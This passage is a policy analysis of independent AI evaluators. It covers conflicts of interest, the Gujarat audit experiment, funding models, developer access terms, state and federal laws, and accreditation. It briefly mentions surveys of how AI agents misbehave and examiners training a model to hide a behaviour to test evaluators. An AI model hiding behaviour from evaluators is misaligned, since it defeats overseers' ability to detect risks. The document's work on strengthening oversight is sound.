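*p* × *R* > *q* × *F* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

Suppose the fee is $2 million a year, an honest report has a 30% chance of losing the client, and *d* is 0.8. The future fees are worth $8 million today, so honesty has an expected cost of $2.4 million. If a hidden problem has a 10% chance of coming out, the evaluator's resulting loss must be more than $24 million for honesty to be more profitable.

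These numbers are invented, but they show why reputation may not be enough to keep a small evaluator honest. A firm with $3 million in assets cannot lose $24 million. Its founders might also lose their careers, which would add to *R*, but a firm that expects to close or be sold within a year or two may not care much about its reputation.

Other business with the developer strengthens the temptation. If the evaluator's parent company also made $20 million a year in profit from the same developer, and a bad report put all of it at risk, *F* would rise to $22 million. The loss from a hidden problem would then have to exceed $264 million. This is the financial reason for the open letter's objection to commercial ties like Accenture's. A large company can lose more than a small one from a scandal, but also from annoying a major partner.

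The model also applies to unpaid evaluators, because access is valuable. If an evaluator raises an extra $1 million a year in donations because it works with a famous developer, losing that access costs it $1 million a year. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would be $12 million.

There are two main ways to lower the threshold. If someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, *q* might fall from 30% to 3%, which would lower the threshold from $24 million to $2.4 million. If the developer still chose the evaluator, but a second evaluator rechecked a random half of all assessments and always found hidden problems, *p* would rise to at least 50% and the threshold would fall to $4.8 million or less.

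Most people care about more than money, and many evaluators took the job because they worry about AI. The model also assumes an evaluator knows it has found a serious problem. In practice, the evidence is often unclear, and someone who fears losing a client may sincerely prefer the more comfortable interpretation. Fines and lawsuits work poorly against this bias because the evaluator hasn't knowingly hidden anything.

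### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a test of what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year.

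The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. In the control group, factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technical staff repeat a random sample of their measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

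Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in their emissions, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were writing down whatever number would let the factory pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the difference came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

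The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with how widely readings vary between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they were most at risk of heavy penalties once the regulator could see accurate readings.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence available that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses and pays it, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Central payment might have done little without the repeat measurements. An AI developer that paid into a common fund but still chose its evaluator would be trying a much weaker reform than the one tested in Gujarat.

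AI evaluation also differs from pollution testing in ways that make the reform harder to copy:

- **Measurement.** Two people who measure the same chimney should get similar results. Two evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users.
- **Numbers.** Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many qualified auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers, and perhaps two or three evaluators with the skills for a particular job, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two names.
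- **Access.** The factories had to have an audit. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can often refuse to let it in, unless the law says otherwise.
- **Consequences.** The Gujarat regulator could fine a factory or close it. An accurate AI evaluation may not change anything if no one has the power to act on it.

Repeat measurement is the most practical idea to borrow. A donor or government could pay a second evaluator to rerun a few randomly chosen tests from each published assessment, without saying in advance which ones. It would be easiest to start with public models, because the second evaluator would not need the developer's permission to use unreleased ones.

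### A common fund

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund that would apply the Gujarat idea to AI. It compares developers that choose their own evaluators with banks that chose their own credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

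Under one proposal, the law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance, with larger fees for more complex assessments. An independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick one it expected to be lenient. The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed stages, such as when it finished collecting data, and the amount would not depend on how many problems the evaluator found.

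The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. It would also pay to help new evaluators gain access and prove their skills. This would be fairer to newcomers than letting developers keep returning to evaluators they already know. An administrator might still hire established evaluators to avoid risk, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating the work among those that qualify.

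Two existing organisations show how such a fund could work or fail. Companies listed on US stock markets must pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors and can take legal action against companies that refuse to pay. Meta, by contrast, chose to fund its own Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta allows on its platforms. Meta put $130 million into a trust and can't withdraw the money, even after a decision it dislikes. But the money will eventually run out, and only Meta can decide whether to add more.

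A voluntary AI fund would have a similar weakness. If four developers paid equal shares and one left after a critical report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. Members could limit the damage by committing several years of funding in advance, as Meta did. Developers might agree to this more readily now, while they are competing to appear responsible, than after an evaluator has embarrassed one of them.

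Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, and might benefit from a compulsory fund. Companies could fairly worry that the fund would keep raising its fees or pay for tests that nobody needs. The proposal therefore includes a yearly audit of the fund and a public body to approve its budget. Even a well-run fund would not solve the problem of access, because its administrator cannot by itself make a developer show an evaluator anything.

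### Commercial pressure without a fee

Developers have commercial reasons to limit cooperation even when the evaluator works for free. The most obvious is the release deadline. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, and an evaluator asks for two more weeks to repeat a test. The delay would cost the developer $70 million, and a rival might release a better model in the meantime. Waiving a $2 million evaluation fee would make almost no difference to the developer's decision about whether to wait.

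An evaluator is more likely to get enough time if it starts testing an earlier version of the model during training. It can then use the last few days before release to check whether the results still hold for the final version. The two sides could also agree early on which results would justify a delay, because it is easier to commit to a delay before anyone knows its consequences. If the evaluator still runs out of time, it can publish its results, clearly labeled as unfinished, and complete them after the release.

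A planned share offering gives a developer another reason to be cautious. News organisations have reported since late 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. In the United States, a company that does this must disclose the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. The company might have to disclose an evaluator's warning about weak safeguards, so its lawyers will want to see the warning early and may argue over its wording.

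The sums are also far larger than any evaluation fee. If a report reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, its owners would lose $5 billion. Many employees own shares, including some who decide what an evaluator can see. Even if they act honestly, owning shares might lead them to ask whether a difficult project could wait until after the offering.

An evaluator can make such delays harder by agreeing a publication date before testing starts. Its staff may learn things that could move the company's share price, so it will also need to bar them from trading the shares and tell them which outsiders they may speak to before the report comes out. Once a company is publicly traded, a careless private conversation about its next model could break the law as well as the contract.

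Trade secrets limit cooperation as long as they are useful to a rival, whoever pays the evaluator. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment had nothing to do with fees. However, many secrets about AI lose their value quickly as other companies catch up, so an evaluator could ask the developer to review its redactions after a year and publish whatever no longer needs protection. Readers could then check whether the evidence supported the evaluator's claims.

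## How laws and shared standards change the evaluator's position

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually turn it away and release its model without any outside assessment. Developers' safety policies allow this. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". Frontier Model Forum (2025), which sets out practices that developers share, also limits third-party assessments to cases "where appropriate", and the developer decides which cases those are.

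Laws and shared standards can each limit a developer's freedom to refuse an evaluator or its terms. If a law requires an outside assessment, a developer that turns away one evaluator has to find another. If every qualified evaluator insists on the same minimum terms, a developer that switches evaluators will still be asked for the same publication rights.

Laws requiring assessments and standards shared among evaluators each work poorly without the other. Evaluators gain little from agreeing on their terms if developers can go without an assessment. When a developer must have an assessment but can negotiate any terms, it has a strong incentive to look for the evaluator that asks for the least.

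A developer that wants the power to block an evaluator's report may not have to look long for an evaluator that will agree. If each qualified evaluator has an 80% chance of refusing such a contract, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of four accepts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With ten evaluators, it is about 89%. The 80% is invented, but at any refusal rate between 0 and 100%, newcomers will strengthen the developer's position unless they insist on the same terms as everyone else.

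Minimum terms also leave the developer free to choose its evaluator. Even if every evaluator has the right to publish, the developer could hire the one whose earlier reports were the least critical. To remove that choice, someone else has to select the evaluator, as the researchers did for Gujarat's pollution audits.

### The terms evaluators have proposed

Evaluators began setting out common terms before any developer had promised them employee-like access. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's invitation to the launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the Forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest.

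Kalkar and colleagues draw on AEF-1 for the rule that people who own a direct stake in a company, or whose immediate family does, should stay out of its evaluation. They also cite the standard on two common complaints, that developers withhold details of how they built a model and that developers demand results too quickly for a confident assessment.

Evaluators added to these terms in autumn 2026. The Forum endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. The September open letter added rules on ownership, payment and commercial ties.

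One of METR's October proposals described a broad survey of how a developer's AI agents misbehave, to try to establish the worst they might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, outside experts would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Tom's Guide reports that METR also wanted people investigating incidents to read transcripts, interview staff and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

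In September, OpenAI published its own list of four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Both sides accept that evaluators should control their findings and disclose conflicts of interest, and that developers may protect real secrets, but they disagree about how this should work in practice.

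METR's proposal and OpenAI's November agreements differ most on access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment, which covers one training run, would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes restrictions on Apollo's team as well. The team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with employees who contact it but are not on an approved list.

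Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The lack of standards is a good reason for evaluators to agree on one quickly, because until they do, the first contracts may become the model for later ones.

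OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues would allow refusals too, but only for a specific reason that the developer shares with the evaluator. This test is stricter because almost any detail of how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property, and naming that category is much easier than explaining why a particular file must stay hidden.

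Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Sam Altman had already promised them employee-like access. According to his post, which thezvi reproduces, nobody had a good answer.

Apollo's terms protect it fairly strongly against redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. An evaluator in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where Anthropic approves the report, has no such assurance.

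The terms are weaker on what Apollo learns in conversation. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need records showing this or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but Apollo needs access to the records to check what it hears.

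OpenAI's principles also give the company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This delay makes sense for security flaws, because immediate publication would help attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own safety policy, since there is nothing to patch and the delay mainly protects the company. A shared standard could allow a fixed number of days for security flaws and only a short comment period for other findings.

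The open letter's rule on commercial ties conflicts most clearly with Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire raises the question of what counts as an independent assessment. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but if it counts, a company could meet a loosely worded requirement for independent assessment by hiring outsiders to help with its research. A standard therefore needs to define which work qualifies.

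A developer can retaliate against an evaluator by not inviting it back, or punish employees who speak to it. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to include legal protections and a way to take serious or unresolved concerns past the responsible managers to the board or a similar body. They think the worst cases should eventually go to a government agency. These measures would help an evaluator whose findings management ignores. But a contract cannot easily make a developer rehire an evaluator, so one that fears losing its next job would be safer under a law that gives several developers a reason to hire it.

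### What the laws require

Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills as of October 2026, and Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice. These measures differ in whether they create work for evaluators or only determine who may do it.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Who chooses or approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Independent outside evaluators must test the company's models | The company finds a qualified evaluator |
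| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced models need an independent audit every year | The company hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Verification organisations need a state designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
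| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five verification organisations | The state's Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months | The US Department of Commerce would license evaluators |

The EU Code and the Illinois law create the most demand, but for different kinds of work. Companies that sign the Code promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will conduct model evaluations, which favours an evaluator that can write and run tests. Illinois requires an audit of whether the company has complied with the relevant section of the law, which includes a duty to publish a safety framework. The auditor would mostly need to read records and interview staff, and might find that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework.

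Neither takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. The Illinois law requires the auditor to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the developer still hires the auditor. A new evaluator that relied on one developer for most of its income might struggle to meet the independence requirement, so it would do well to find other income before 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases. At that pace, a developer would release about seven more models between November 2026 and the start of 2028. It would release about six between yearly audits, or about three between audits on the FRONTIER AI Act's six-month cycle. Under either schedule, an auditor could not test every model as it came out, so it would probably need to examine how the company makes its release decisions.

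Under California's SB 813, an organisation earns its designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to use designated organisations. The designation may still be useful outside California. A developer looking for an auditor in Illinois could treat it as evidence of competence, and a new evaluator could show it to companies that don't know its founders.

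Verification is voluntary in Connecticut, but companies have a reason to take part because they can use a passing result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This could tempt them to seek out lenient verifiers, but the state approves the verifiers and sets the risk standards, which should limit the problem.

Other states have not gone as far. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether verification organisations would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence for them, which the state could revoke if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

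The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license organisations to audit leading models twice a year. It would protect those organisations from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. It would also override some state laws on AI, so an evaluator would be taking a risk if it built its business around the Illinois law alone.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it proposes that the government act only if an evaluation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The threshold is harm that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. METR has judged the catastrophic risk low in its published reviews of Anthropic so far, so those findings would not have led to government action under such a law. Most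 evaluator findings are less serious, such as a monitoring gap or a flawed argument, and a law with this threshold would leave the company to decide how to respond.

Laws that make developers hire auditors do little to help people who test models uninvited. These testers would benefit more from the safe harbour that researchers have proposed, which would protect them from account suspensions that stop their work.

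### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

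The accord is voluntary, and its wording leaves a company free to hire a single evaluator of its own choosing. A company could refuse METR and hire a less demanding evaluator without breaking its promise. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord's reliance on self-regulation risks devaluing independent verification. The president seems comfortable with self-regulation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes him praising the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

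The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements with four evaluators supported its commitments under the accord. However, thezvi points out that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger September 12 promise of employee-like access. If developers can meet a weak public commitment by doing less than they had already promised, people may come to judge them by the weaker commitment.

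The accord may help a new evaluator most with companies that have said less about outside evaluators than Anthropic and OpenAI have. The newcomer can ask Meta, Google, SpaceXAI or Nvidia which evaluator it has chosen and what that evaluator may examine. None of them has to reply, but an executive who signed the accord in front of the president may want to give a good answer.

Public opinion also puts pressure on developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. People often support safety rules in a poll without thinking much about the drawbacks, so the poll is weak evidence of which law they would want, but it does suggest that a developer would find it hard to campaign openly against outside assessment.

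### Government institutes as partners and competitors

Government institutes can help a new evaluator before any developer will. An institute that needs a test for a particular danger can write it alone, develop it with outside experts, or pay an outside organisation to write it independently. The institute has good reasons to work alone when the test involves classified information, but doing so is expensive and does not help other evaluators develop.

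The second and third options can help a new evaluator, as UK AISI's contract with Apollo Research did in Apollo's first year. The evaluator gets paid, and a public body learns how good the evaluator's staff are. A developer may also trust a reference from an institute that has already worked with the developer's unreleased models.

The institutes also offer free guidance. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a best-practice document from a group of institutes in ten jurisdictions, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption". The group, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Kenya.

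UK AISI says the guidance, the network's first, should make results from different evaluators easier to compare. The institute has also released an Engineering Playbook for people who build evaluations. A four-person evaluator that follows published methods can at least show a developer that it did not invent its own.

The guidance does not yet cover every question a developer will ask. UK AISI reports that participants in a discussion among the institutes disagreed or were unsure about which measures evaluators should prioritise when money is short, how much they should publish about dangerous capabilities, and how closely their reports should follow a template.

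Government institutes also compete with private evaluators, mainly for time with unreleased models. A developer has limited staff to set up access in the week before a launch, and if it can take only one evaluator, it may well choose the institute. The institute can handle classified information, does not need the developer's money, and belongs to a state that could regulate the company.

A small evaluator can sometimes avoid this competition by giving its tests to the institute, which then runs them on a model that the evaluator could not have tested itself. But the institute decides what to do with the results, and the evaluator's role could be as limited as that of Kenya's institute in the joint exercise on AI agents.

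The draft Great American AI Act would create a more serious conflict of interest, because CAISI would license private evaluators while continuing to test models itself. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves evaluators should not carry out evaluations. CAISI might set requirements that suit its own methods, or hesitate to license an organisation that had criticised its work. A separate licensing body would cost more but would avoid this conflict because it would not test models.

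### Proposals for independent verification organisations

Several of these laws use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an expert body officially approved to judge whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a full system of IVOs could work. Such a system would change the evaluator's negotiations with developers at almost every stage.

The evaluator would first write a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the information needed. An oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The proposal draws on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that they need the data they request from large online platforms and allows platforms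 to offer other data instead.

If a company still fails to produce the information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the company would not be allowed to present this as a pass. This rule would be worth adopting in ordinary contracts now, because an evaluator that receives only half the records it asked for may feel pressure to say something reassuring about those.

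After the evaluation, the company could correct problems and dispute findings. The evaluator would retest the corrections and check that they had not caused new problems. A separate panel of experts would handle technical disputes. Each finding would apply only to the version and use that the evaluator had examined. For instance, a company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an outside evaluation.

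The proposal gives evaluators much stronger access rights, but it could leave the public with less information than it gets now. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company needed to take corrective action. Dispute panels and businesses using the system would see the parts relevant to them. The public would get only a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations, plus combined findings from many evaluations. METR's public reviews of Anthropic contain far more of the reasoning behind each conclusion. An evaluator should be careful about trading its publication rights for guaranteed access, because an oversight body can also be slow, underfunded or too close to the industry.

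The proposal would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell their clients. Under that rule, Apollo could not both sell OpenAI its monitoring software and assess OpenAI's monitoring. A newcomer that expects such rules to become law should decide early whether it wants to evaluate developers or sell them advice and repairs.

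Few of the necessary institutions exist. Kalkar and colleagues say there is still no way to certify individual AI evaluators and no body to run the common fund. They also object that current laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few leading models, when most organisations need to know how an AI product will affect their own staff and customers. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that might benefit from a wider market, but so would many newcomers. An evaluator that understands schools could test an AI tutor without first persuading OpenAI to show it an unreleased model, though it might still need technical information from the developer.

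### Who would gain from accreditation

Accreditation could give new evaluators the recognised qualification they lack, so they would depend less on well-known advisers or a founder's former colleagues. A rule that developers must use accredited evaluators would also stop a company from choosing an unqualified friend and calling the result independent.

Accreditation has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. In a hypothetical case where paperwork, security tests and staff training cost $300,000 a year, they would take 20% of a $1.5 million budget but only 1% of a $30 million budget. A licensing body might well treat security measures like METR's as the minimum.

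Experience requirements could shut newcomers out altogether if evaluators need a record of testing unreleased models to get a licence, and a licence to get access to those models. Kalkar and colleagues want future assignments to depend partly on the quality of an organisation's past evaluations. This would reward good work, but it would also favour organisations that have already done evaluations. Connecticut's limit of five organisations could have a similar effect, because each established evaluator that takes a place leaves one fewer for newcomers.

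Kalkar and colleagues propose measures that would help new evaluators. An organisation could qualify for one kind of work, such as testing AI tutors, without showing that it could also assess cyberattacks. Small organisations could meet the quality requirements with written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. Several could apply together, with one of them responsible for the result. Evaluators could also show their skills in proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, where whoever sets the test knows the right answer.

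A proficiency test would be the fairest way to admit new evaluators, because it measures what people can do rather than whom they have worked for. An examiner could train a model to hide a particular behaviour and see which applicants found it. A newcomer that found it when a famous evaluator did not would have evidence of its ability that no developer could easily dismiss. But METR's criticism of Anthropic's trials would apply too, so the examiner would need to include behaviour that is rare or hard to trigger.

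The science of evaluation is still developing, which is another reason not to make the rules too detailed yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results show much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. If regulators approve a fixed list of methods now, established evaluators will have helped to write it, and a newcomer with a better method may have to wait years for permission to use it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding requirements gradually as researchers validate new methods.

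Accreditation also has to be revocable. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that professional associations publish their membership criteria, investigate complaints and remove members where appropriate. After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, each developer decided separately whether to keep using the firm. An oversight body could have paused new assignments to Irregular until someone had checked the repairs, giving other evaluators a chance to do the work.

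A narrow accreditation based on proficiency tests would probably help newcomers, while a general licence that required years of experience would mostly protect METR, Apollo and the few others that already have that experience. California has not yet designated anyone, so new evaluators still have time to argue for the narrow kind. They can also prepare by keeping the documents that either kind would probably require, including a written plan for each evaluation, a record of every change to it, and a list of staff's financial interests.
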